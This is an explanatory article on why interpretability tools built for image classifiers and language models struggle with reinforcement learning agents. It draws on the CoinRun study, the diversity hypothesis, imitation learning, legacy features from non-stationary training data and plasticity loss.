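# Why reinforcement learning agents are harder to interpret than supervised models

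## What does interpreting a network assume, and what changes with an agent?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training process sets the constants in these operations, called weights, so the people who build a network can know that it works without knowing how. For each input, every layer of the network produces intermediate numbers called activations. Most interpretability work consists of reading these activations, changing them, or both.

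Researchers developed most methods for interpreting networks on image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures, and on language models, which start by learning to predict the next word of existing text. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions in an environment. This network has layers, weights and activations, as a classifier does, so nearly every tool built for classifiers will run on it. But each tool relies on assumptions about where the inputs come from and what the outputs mean, and an agent can violate those assumptions without any sign from the tool.

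### One room, two ways of learning

In a simple example, a room is a four-by-four grid of squares, with an exit in the top right corner and two pits in the middle of the second row. To train a classifier on this room by supervised learning, someone prepares ten thousand pictures of it, each with one square marked, and labels each picture by whether a pit touches the marked square. Training compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The pictures and labels exist before training begins, and the network's output for one picture doesn't affect the next. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed.

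Now an agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time, without being told which step is correct. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing for falling into a pit, and either outcome ends the episode.

The state is whatever determines what can happen next, here the agent's position. The observation is what the network receives. If the network receives a view of the whole room from above, it can determine the state from its observation. If it receives only the four squares touching the agent, it can't, because the two squares just below the pits produce identical observations, although one is a step closer to the exit. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the first case a Markov decision process and the second a partially observed Markov decision process. Under partial observation, the agent needs some memory, often a recurrent network, which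 carries activations from one step to the next.

The policy is the function from observations to action probabilities, for instance 80 percent right and 20 percent down. The agent draws its step from those probabilities. A recorded walk, with all its observations, actions and rewards, is a rollout. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

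Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the shortest walk from the start takes six steps and has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its current policy. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. In practice a network has to estimate the value, and "value function" usually refers to that estimate.

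Suppose the agent is in the second square of the top row, with the exit two steps to the right and a pit directly below. It steps right 80 percent of the time and down 20 percent, and from the next square it always walks into the exit. Stepping right is worth 0.9, stepping down is worth 0, and the value of the square is 0.72, so stepping right has an advantage of 0.18 and stepping down has one of −0.72. Now suppose the policy gets worse in the next square, and the agent falls into the other pit from there half the time. The original square looks the same, but stepping right from it is worth only 0.45, and the advantage of stepping right drops to 0.09. The training signal for one square depends on how the agent behaves in other squares and changes whenever training changes that behaviour, whereas the written answers in the picture task stay fixed.

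Most of the agents that interpretability researchers have trained for themselves come from proximal policy optimization (PPO) or a close relative. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) classes PPO as an on-policy actor-critic method. "On-policy" means that it learns from data the current policy has just collected, and "actor-critic" means that it trains a policy and a value function side by side, often as two outputs of one network. PPO works in a cycle:

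1. The current policy acts for a while, usually in many copies of the environment at once, and the program stores the rollouts.
2. The program estimates the advantage of each action taken. The simplest estimate is the one-step error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. For the step right in the example, that gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.72 = 0.18, the same figure as before, because the value estimates happen to be exact.
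3. An update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. PPO limits the change by withdrawing the incentive to move an action's probability once it has shifted by a set fraction, often a fifth. The same update pulls the value function towards the returns that the agent obtained.
4. The program throws the rollouts away, and the new policy collects fresh ones.

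The policy thus determines its own training data. The shortest routes to the exit take six steps. One goes up the left-hand side and along the top row, and the others cross the lower half of the room and go up the right-hand side. If the agent happens to do better with the top row early in training, it soon stops gathering data about the right-hand side. What its network computes there will then depend on a few early visits and on whatever carries over from other squares.

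### What the tools take for granted

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that responds to some property of the input. Ideally each unit would be one feature, but in practice single units respond to several unrelated properties. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats superposition as a hypothesis that may turn out to be useful without being true. If it is true, shrinking an agent's network to make it easier to interpret could make it harder, since fewer dimensions may mean more overlap.

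A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. To find out whether the walking agent's network represents "a pit touches me", a researcher records its activations on many squares, labels each square, and fits the probe to predict the labels from the activations. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, explains that the probe has to be weak so that it cannot work out the concept itself; if it succeeds, the activations must already carry the concept. Success still shows only a correlation, because the network may not use what the probe reads.

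Interventions test what causes a network's output by changing its activations. Ablation deletes an activation, for example by setting it to zero, and records how the output changes. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it took on a different input. In a common example, a researcher gives a language model "the capital of France is" but substitutes activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the substituted activations carried the information about which country was named. Patching requires two inputs that differ only in the property under study.

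Attribution divides responsibility for an output among the inputs or among the activations of a hidden layer. Many versions use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For an image classifier, the natural output to explain is the score for a class such as "cat", and anyone looking at the picture can judge whether that score is right. Even for classifiers, attribution has a mixed record. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some gradient methods produce attribution maps that do not depend on the model at all.

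Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to. It either starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the unit fires strongly, or searches a dataset for the examples that excite the unit most. The results of the search depend heavily on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had people name the meaning of directions inside the language model BERT, and the names differed dramatically depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

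A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its main purpose is to undo superposition. The rewriting loses some information. When Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features in the dictionary also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one.

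| Tool | What it takes for granted | What goes wrong with an agent | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Representative inputs with correct labels | The policy decides which inputs occur; often nobody knows the right action | Acting (inputs); training (missing answers) |
| Ablation and patching | Matched inputs and an output to compare | One changed action alters every later input | Acting |
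| Attribution | An output that someone can score on its own | An action is good or bad through what follows it | Acting |
| Feature visualization | Varied training inputs that call for general features | Many environments repeat a few visual patterns | Narrow environment |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations that represent the network's whole use | Rollouts cover only where the policy goes, and go stale as it changes | Acting (coverage); training (staleness) |

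Unlike the other rows, the feature-visualization row describes a difficulty that comes from the game the agent was trained on rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays the video game CoinRun and reported that reinforcement learning models pose "distinctive challenges" for interpretability techniques. The challenge it singles out is that environments like CoinRun are on the border between encouraging memorization and encouraging generalization. A classifier trained on the same few visual patterns would probably develop the same unreadable features.

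Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and call the analysis of recurrent agents "uniquely challenging". First, a recurrent network's activations depend on the agent's history, so researchers cannot feed it shuffled observations. They need coherent trajectories that the agent could really experience, and they have to choose a policy that generates enough of them to cover the environment. Second, many of the analysis tools the team considered need the correct target at each moment. In a simulated moon landing, it can be extremely hard to say which thruster the agent should fire, even though every law of motion is known.

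The researchers' own results suggest how much interpretation depends on having labels. In one experiment, the agent moved around a ring of ten positions and learned to predict a signal that appeared at only one of them. The researchers knew the true position at every step, so they could colour a map of the network's hidden states by position. In the better of two designs, the states clustered by position. Ordinary interpretability methods worked on this agent because the environment was simple enough to supply the labels. The experiments give less support to the word "uniquely", since they compare agents with one another and never with a supervised recurrent network.

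The evidence on patching is more direct and comes from a language model. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a model that operates live websites and sometimes invents page elements. To get matched pairs of valid and invented steps, they took valid steps and removed the chosen action from the list of options. Only 38 percent of these edits produced an invented action, and the two runs could not be compared after a single step. Scrambling the list of options should show how much the model relies on it, but in half of the valid steps the model had used the same value earlier and recovered it from the record of its past actions.

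### Difficulties of training and difficulties of acting

Aghzal and colleagues used an existing language model and did no reinforcement learning on the web task, yet patching still failed. The failure in this case therefore comes from the closed loop, in which a network's outputs change its later inputs, rather than from learning the task by trial and error.

Behavioural cloning gives a general way to separate difficulties that come from acting from those that come from how the agent was trained. A researcher records the trained agent's walks through the room, then trains a second network by supervised learning to copy the recorded steps. This clone learns from a fixed dataset with an answer for every observation, but once it starts walking, each step determines what it sees next, as it does for the original. A difficulty that affects both networks comes from acting, while one that affects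 only the original probably comes from its training.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a clone's mistakes can compound when its actions affect the situations it meets next. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε on the situations its expert met. If its errors had no effect on later situations, it would make about Tε mistakes in a run of T steps. When they do have an effect, the expected number can reach the order of T²ε, because one wrong step may put the clone somewhere the expert never went, where it has no recorded answers to follow. With an error rate of 1 percent and runs of 50 steps, that is the difference between half a mistake per run and as many as 25. This is a worst case, and the damage is far smaller where mistakes are easy to recover from. But it shows that a network's accuracy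 on a fixed dataset, which is what most interpretability tools implicitly study, can be a poor guide to how the network behaves when it acts.

By this test, several entries in the table come from acting, because the clone shares them. Its inputs depend on its outputs, its runs diverge after one altered action, and its steps matter because of their consequences. The clone avoids other problems because its data did not shift while it learned, its targets did not change with its behaviour, and it has no value function fitted to its earlier returns.

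DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose as a remedy for cloning, shares features with both supervised and reinforcement learning. It lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the dataset and trains again. Errors then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Every target is an expert's answer, as in supervised learning, but the dataset changes with the learner's policy, as in reinforcement learning. Shifting data and missing answers are therefore separate features that reinforcement learning combines. If an experiment finds that an agent is harder to interpret than its clone, the cause lies in training, but researchers would need a third network, trained in DAgger's manner, to tell which feature was responsible.

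## What happened when image-classifier tools were tried on a game-playing agent?

Hilton and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, applied tools from image-classifier research to it, and reported which ones worked. They had no clone of the agent for comparison. Other researchers had already studied the internals of game-playing agents, but Hilton and colleagues also suggested in their 2020 study that such agents are hard to interpret more because of the game than because of the learning method.

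### An agent built to be read

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent's character runs from left to right, over boxes and chasms and past buzzsaws and moving enemies, to a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new layout for every level, so memorizing a few routes doesn't help. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, with two small squares in the top left corner whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for delay by a discount factor of 0.999 per step.

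The network has five convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a number for each position, and these numbers together are called a channel. At the end of the network, nine units give the policy and one gives the value. The team trained the network with PPO for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed on fewer than 1% of levels.

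The researchers made several of these choices to make the agent easier to interpret. They left out memory to avoid having to visualize several frames at once. They also cut a standard design from twelve convolutional layers to five, which concentrated the features that detect objects in the third layer instead of spreading them over many. The resulting agent is probably easier to interpret than most, but many of its remaining failures came from the missing memory. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw that had been in plain view a moment earlier, and the agent jumped into the saw.

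### Clouds of colour

Gradient-based feature visualization starting from random noise works well on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. On the CoinRun agent, it gave comparable pictures only for the first layer, where units match simple pixel patterns. For deeper layers, it produced featureless clouds of colour.

The team tried several fixes, but none noticeably improved the pictures. A standard remedy is to jitter the picture between adjustments, so that only patterns that survive small shifts can build up, and they tried both more and less jitter. They penalized the garish pure colours in the middle of the clouds, but this only shrank the garish area. They aimed at combinations of units instead of single units. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, added noise to the frames, and briefly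 tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it.

They think this happens because CoinRun requires very little vision. Only a handful of visual patterns appear in the game, so the agent can tell a buzzsaw from a box by the arrangement of a few pixels. A filter that checks those pixels works on every frame of the game. But the gradient search moves through the space of all possible pictures, nearly all of which look nothing like CoinRun, and the filter's response to those is arbitrary. The clouds do excite the unit, but they are unrelated to what it does during play.

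If the search fails because it produces images unlike those in the game, restricting it to plausible frames might help. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) tested this approach on 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. The method first trains a generative model to produce plausible frames of the environment, then searches only among the frames this model can produce. It can look for a road scene in which the driving agent's only option is to brake hard, or one with an exceptionally low expected score. Researchers can learn a good deal from such frames about when an agent brakes, but less about what any unit inside it computes.

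The contrast with photograph classifiers is also smaller than it looks, because the synthesized visualizations that failed on CoinRun were not very informative on ImageNet either. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how much such images help people, using more than 130,000 responses on nine models. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that excited a given unit more, using a set of reference images as a guide. With real photographs as the guide, they chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. Synthesized images helped less for every model, and when the choice was slightly harder, people who relied on them did little better than guessing.

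### Looking at the game instead

Real examples worked on CoinRun too. The team sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and recorded the activations of the third layer, which has 32 channels. Each position in each frame gives a row of 32 numbers. Stacked together, the rows form a tall table X, and a method called non-negative matrix factorization approximates it by the product of two smaller tables:

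X ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a direction, or fixed mixture of channels, and W contains the strength of each direction at each position. For each direction, the team cut out and examined the patches of screen where it was strongest.

The researchers could name most of the 16 directions they displayed, including coins, buzzsaws, steps and the left ends of platforms. Some directions had two meanings. The one for coins also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, but CoinRun always shows the speed in the same corner, so one channel can represent two unrelated things in different parts of the screen without ambiguity.

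The patches that activate a direction most strongly can also mislead. For one direction, these patches all contain buzzsaws, but during ordinary play the direction often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby, so a label based only on the patches would be too narrow.

### Good news and bad news

An agent may not use everything a layer detects. To find out what it uses, Hilton and colleagues divided the value function's output among the third layer's activations. The value of a frame x is V(x) = F(A(x)), where A computes that layer's activations and F is the rest of the network. The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F at A(x). This fails when the output has levelled off. For example, if F rises from 0 to 0.5 as a coin activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat up to 2, the gradient at 2 is zero. The coin gets no credit, although the value would be 0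 without it.

The team used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the coin example, the slope is 0.5 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so it averages 0.25. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 attributes the full 0.5 to the coin. In general, the attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), so they account for the whole value apart from a constant baseline.

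Factorizing these attributions, with the positive and negative parts kept separate, worked better than factorizing the activations because it favoured features that affect the output over features that are merely active. The researchers could then replay a run with each feature shown in its own colour and see a coin raise the value or an enemy lower it.

The team also searched for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates, which reinforcement learning provides and ordinary classifiers lack. At such steps, either something unexpected happened or the value function was badly off. On one step, the value rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and activated the coin feature. On another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the model misidentified the agent's own crouching, grey-blue figure as a buzzsaw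 against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to change the agent's behaviour.

Other attributions made less sense. In one frame the buzzsaw feature counted as good news at one position and bad news right beside it. The team's best guess is that correlated cues are responsible, and they give a toy example. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view:

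| Possible network | Effect of the coin | Effect of the long wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Second | +3 | −1 | +2 |

If the two cues always appear together, both networks give the same answer on every frame, and almost nothing in training favors one over the other. Attribution on the second network would correctly assign −1 to the wall, but a reader who concluded that walls are dangerous in this game would be wrong.

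The same ambiguity affects attributions that look sensible. A third network could add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. Only frames that show one cue without the other can resolve the ambiguity, and researchers can create them by moving the coin to a random place in the level. In such levels, the published CoinRun agent generally ignores the coin, unless it happens to run into it, and continues to the far end. Photograph collections also contain correlated cues, but some of the correlations an agent sees may come from its own behavior, since its actions determine which parts of a level appear together on the screen.

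Attribution gave its strangest results on unusual frames. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features received large positive and negative attributions at once, and a good part of the total fell outside the directions that the factorization had found. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for the first result. For the second, they pointed out that the factorization weights every frame equally, so a rare frame has almost no influence on the directions. This makes the method weaker for investigating failures, because a competent agent, by definition, rarely fails.

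### Blinding the agent

The strongest evidence in the study comes from editing the network. If a direction v really carries information about buzzsaws, then removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills alone. The team built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which deletes whatever part of an activation points along v and keeps the rest. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that the later layers no longer received that direction. In practice v was close to a single channel, and the edit amounted to disconnecting it. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels, a number that matters because the original agent so seldom failed.

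| Agent | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving-enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold and nothing else got worse. The enemy edit was a little less selective, since collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, though enemies can change direction before they hit the agent.

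The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete. An agent that couldn't see buzzsaws at all would fail on about 32 percent of levels because of them, but the edited agent failed on less than 13 percent, so it must have had other ways of detecting them. The feature the team had named was part of the agent's buzzsaw detection, but perhaps not the larger part. Repeating the procedure made the agent roughly 50 percent blind to buzzsaws, and going further damaged its other abilities.

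### The diversity hypothesis

The tools worked in the third layer. The layers before it seemed to hold memorized arrangements of colour, and the layers after it held mixtures of objects that Hilton and colleagues couldn't decipher. They noticed that the third layer deals with the positions of objects, which CoinRun randomizes from one level to the next. The game's artwork, by contrast, comes from a small fixed set, and its rules never change.

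From this they drew the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. Their reason for the "only if" half is that a network that sees little variety can memorize its data, so training doesn't push it to form features general enough for a person to recognize. They expect the "if" half to hold very often but not always, because variety that is irrelevant to the task may produce no features.

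To test the idea, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, then judged eight features per agent on whether each feature consistently responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value function made sense. The table gives both agents' results, rounded to whole percentages.

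| Training levels | New levels completed | Features interpretable, first rater | Features interpretable, second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 53%, 15% | 9%, 4% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 23%, 14% | 9%, 6% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11%, 15% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 24% | 26%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90%, 54% | 56%, 73% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91%, 96% | 70%, 78% |

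Every agent completed more than 99 percent of its own training levels, so the differences between the agents don't come from how well they played those levels. The agents trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorized how many steps were left, and their features detected irrelevant background objects.

Generalization and feature readability both improved overall with more training levels, but not in step. Agents trained on 1,000 levels did noticeably better on new levels than agents trained on 100, yet their features were still unreadable. In OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, a set of 16 such games that includes a version of CoinRun, agents need 500 to 1,000 training levels before they generalize to new ones at all. Readable features became common in the CoinRun study only at about ten times that number. If generalization does produce interpretable features, a modest amount of it isn't enough.

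The researchers acknowledge flaws in their study. The raters could often guess how many levels an agent had been trained on, because an agent that has memorized its levels has an unusually smooth value curve. The researchers also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards a trend. The raters disagreed a lot. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one rater found 53 percent of the features interpretable and the other 9 percent. The researchers describe their hypothesis as "highly unproven".

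Another problem with the scoring is that a feature lost marks if it tied the value to background objects, on the grounds that the background shouldn't matter. But the background does matter to an agent that has memorized 100 levels, because it shows how far along the level the agent is. "This feature recognizes the hill near the end of level 40" would be a good interpretation, but it would count as a failure. The interpretability scores therefore partly measured whether features were general.

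### Diversity in robots and photographs

A later study of robots separates the two properties. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) examined vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model π0.5 after it was fine-tuned on demonstrations from either LIBERO, which has 130 tasks, or DROID, which has 1,545. They called a feature general if it fired at a recognizable event, such as a grasp, across many episodes, and memorized if it was tied to one episode or scene.

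Labelling thousands of features by hand was impractical, so the team labelled 30 for each collection and fitted a simple classifier to statistics such as how often a feature switches on and in what share of episodes. By this measure, 2.6 percent of the features were general after training on LIBERO and 10.8 percent after DROID. Some of them controlled the robot. For example, when the team strengthened a feature that fires as the gripper lines up over an object, the robot hovered above the object and never picked it up.

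More variety went with more general features, as the diversity hypothesis would predict, but not with more interpretable ones. The researchers inspected random samples of 20 features from each of two layers and found a clear meaning for 34 of 40 on LIBERO and 31 of 40 on DROID. Most memorized features were easy to describe, though each corresponded to a single scene, such as one kitchen or one chessboard. The samples are too small to distinguish the two figures, but they show no sign of the steep climb in the CoinRun table. The rise in generality also needs some caution, because each collection had its own classifier and DROID is larger than LIBERO as well as more varied.

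*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against expecting too much from any such dictionary, since a policy's internal representations need not form clean abstractions that carry over between tasks. Its method first takes events from the robot's rollouts, then scores features by how well they match those events. This would be a useful check on the CoinRun ratings because the events are fixed before anyone looks at a feature.

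Evidence from photographs is less direct. Zimmermann and colleagues compared models trained on 1 million ImageNet pictures with models of the same design pretrained on 400 million pictures from the web. People found the units of the second group no easier to understand. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, but the comparison varied the amount of data, not specifically its variety, and ImageNet may already be diverse enough that more variety would have little effect. In the models with more data, later layers were more interpretable than earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the models with less data. This fits the idea of separate levels of abstraction.

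### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

The CoinRun experiment, the best evidence on this question, shows that reinforcement learning doesn't prevent a network from forming features that people can name. All of its agents learned through PPO, and their features ranged from mostly unreadable to mostly readable depending on the number of levels. The robot models learned by behavioural cloning, yet the great majority of their features were memorized. Narrow training data therefore seems to be enough to produce memorized features without trial and error.

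The deciding experiment for feature visualization would be to train the same five-layer network to label the objects in CoinRun frames, using supervised learning, and then run the same gradient search. If Hilton and colleagues are right about pixel shortcuts, the search should produce clouds for this classifier too, because a few pixels would be enough to identify a buzzsaw whether the network was trained on labels or rewards. It is an open question whether classifiers trained on such narrow images fail in this way.

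One of the team's own results casts some doubt on the narrow-environment explanation. When they gave the game randomly generated artwork, the frames became more varied but the clouds remained. They argued that variety has to be judged by what the task requires, and that an agent could still get through the new version with shortcuts. That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because researchers can dismiss any variety that fails to help as variety the task didn't require. To test the hypothesis, they need a measure of diversity that they can calculate before they look at the features, which the team lists among its open questions.

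Results from Atari games suggest that the learning algorithm itself has some effect on whether these tools produce recognizable images. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared agents from seven algorithms, all with the same convolutional layers. For the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers synthesized inputs that excite the networks' output units. The image for an agent trained with Rainbow showed recognizable submarine positions and a seabed. The image for an agent trained with DQN, the simpler algorithm on which Rainbow builds, showed nothing recognizable. If the game's simple graphics were the only obstacle, both images should have been unrecognizable. The comparison is weak, however, because it shows one representative agent for each algorithm, and because Rainbow's output unit represents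 the probability of a low score while DQN's represents an expected return.

Agents playing the same game learn from different images. Such and colleagues found a unit that detects submarines in a Seaquest agent trained with Ape-X, another relative of DQN, but found no such unit in agents evolved by random mutation and selection. The Ape-X agent also played in a part of the game that the other agents seldom reached, while one group of evolved agents settled into the same mediocre routine as agents trained with a policy-gradient method. An agent's experience is therefore narrow partly because of its policy, not just because of the game.

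## What does a changing stream of training data leave in the network?

An agent's policy determines what the agent sees, and training keeps changing the policy. By the end of training, the network has learned from a long series of datasets, most of which its final policy would not produce. Researchers usually work out what a feature means from rollouts of the finished agent. If the network still has features that it formed on earlier data, those rollouts may not reveal what those features mean.

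### Three moving parts in a fixed room

Data are non-stationary when their distribution changes over time. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent faces non-stationary data even if its environment never changes, and describe three sources. All three occur in the four-by-four room from earlier, with its two pits and its exit in the top right corner.

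First, the agent visits different states as it learns. An untrained agent moves around the bottom left corner and rarely reaches the top row. Once it has learned the route along the top row, it mostly visits states on that route.

True values also change with the policy. When the agent began to fall into the second pit half the time, the true value of the second square in the top row dropped from 0.72 to 0.36, so a value function that had learned the old value exactly would now be wrong.

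Finally, bootstrapping makes the training targets drift even when the policy is fixed, because each target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. Suppose the agent always takes the same six-step route, all its value estimates start at 0, and each round of training moves every estimate all the way to its target, r + γV(s′). After the first round, only the last square before the exit has a nonzero value, which is 1. After the second round, the square before it has a value of 0.9. The target for the starting square stays at 0 for five rounds and then jumps to 0.59. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the drift lasts much longer.

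### Early data and lasting errors

Igl and colleagues used a classifier to test whether such changes have permanent effects, because any change to an agent's training data also changes how the agent explores, which makes the results hard to interpret. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the first 1,000 epochs, they altered the data in one of three ways. For the remaining 1,500, every network trained on the full, correct dataset.

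One network began with a small fraction of the pictures and received more after each epoch, much as an agent gradually explores its environment. Another began with wrong labels, which the researchers corrected a few at a time, to resemble the consistent bias of a poor value function. For a third network, they redrew the wrong labels every epoch to resemble fluctuating errors.

| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
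|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn each epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few pictures, gradually completed | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks fitted their training pictures almost perfectly. On new pictures, however, the network that began with few examples made 58 percent more errors than the one trained on unaltered data, and 1,500 epochs on the full dataset did not close the gap. All of its training labels were correct, so introducing the data in stages was enough to cause the extra errors.

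The experiment only roughly imitates reinforcement learning, as the researchers say. Following common practice in that field, they also kept the learning rate constant and left out batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. The effect might be smaller with a more typical training setup for classifiers.

### Legacy features

Igl and colleagues explain the result with their legacy-feature hypothesis, which holds that when the data change, a network tends to reuse the features it already has instead of learning new ones. If the old features are good enough to fit the new training data, they can remain indefinitely, even if they generalize poorly.

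This predicts that slightly flawed early features should do more harm than useless ones, because the network won't reuse useless ones. To test this, the team trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed amount of corruption, then for 800 epochs on the full dataset. To measure how useful the early features were, they also froze a copy of them after the first stage and trained only a new last layer on the correct data. Features that supported about 30 percent accuracy barely affected the final network, while those that supported about 60 percent markedly reduced its test accuracy.

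The hypothesis also predicts that a network with flawed legacy features will need more features in total, since each one separates the classes less reliably. The researchers recorded the last hidden layer's activations on 10,000 test pictures and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly the activations vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so if the values fall off quickly, the layer relies on a few directions. As predicted, the values fell off more slowly in networks with useful but flawed early features than in networks whose early features were useless or ideal. These directions are a mathematical stand-in for features, though, and nobody checked whether a person could name them.

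If the damage is in the hidden layers and the outputs are sound, a new network trained to reproduce those outputs should not acquire the damage. This kind of training is called distillation, with the new network as the student and the original as the teacher. On CIFAR-10, students of the damaged networks matched the test accuracy of the network trained on unaltered data. This is not very surprising, because the teachers classified 99.8 percent of the training images correctly, so their students learned from nearly perfect labels. But it confirms that the teachers' outputs on the training data were not the problem.

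Iterated Relearning, the team's method for agents, trains an agent with PPO, distills its policy and value function into a freshly initialized network, continues training that network, and repeats. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, it improved average performance on new levels. In one game, Climber, performance rose on new levels but not on the training levels, which fits the idea that distillation removed effects of earlier data from the hidden layers. The evidence from agents is weaker than that from classifiers, because distillation can improve a network even when its training data never changed.

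### Networks that stop learning

Much of the later research concerns a different kind of damage, plasticity loss, which *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes as a network gradually losing its ability to adapt to new data, objectives or tasks. A common symptom is dormant units, whose average activation over a batch of inputs falls below a small threshold. In 2023, Sokar and colleagues described dormant units in reinforcement learning and proposed resetting them during training.

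Training problems can be worse in larger networks. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large, fully connected networks developed more dormant units in their value functions, and that their gradients collapsed late in training. Large networks with only some of these connections largely avoided both problems.

In PPO, the decline can end in collapse, as *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) shows for an agent that plays the Atari game Phoenix. The policy's activations became so poor that it could hardly act differently in different states. PPO's limit on changes to action probabilities should have prevented sudden damage, but it failed at the same time. This makes sense because if a network barely distinguishes two states, an update meant for one also changes the other. By then the network had lost too much plasticity to recover.

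Researchers haven't settled on what causes plasticity loss. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists proposed explanations including poor features, dormant units and a sharper loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights have large effects on the error. It also notes that an earlier study of plasticity loss in PPO covered only agents with discrete actions.

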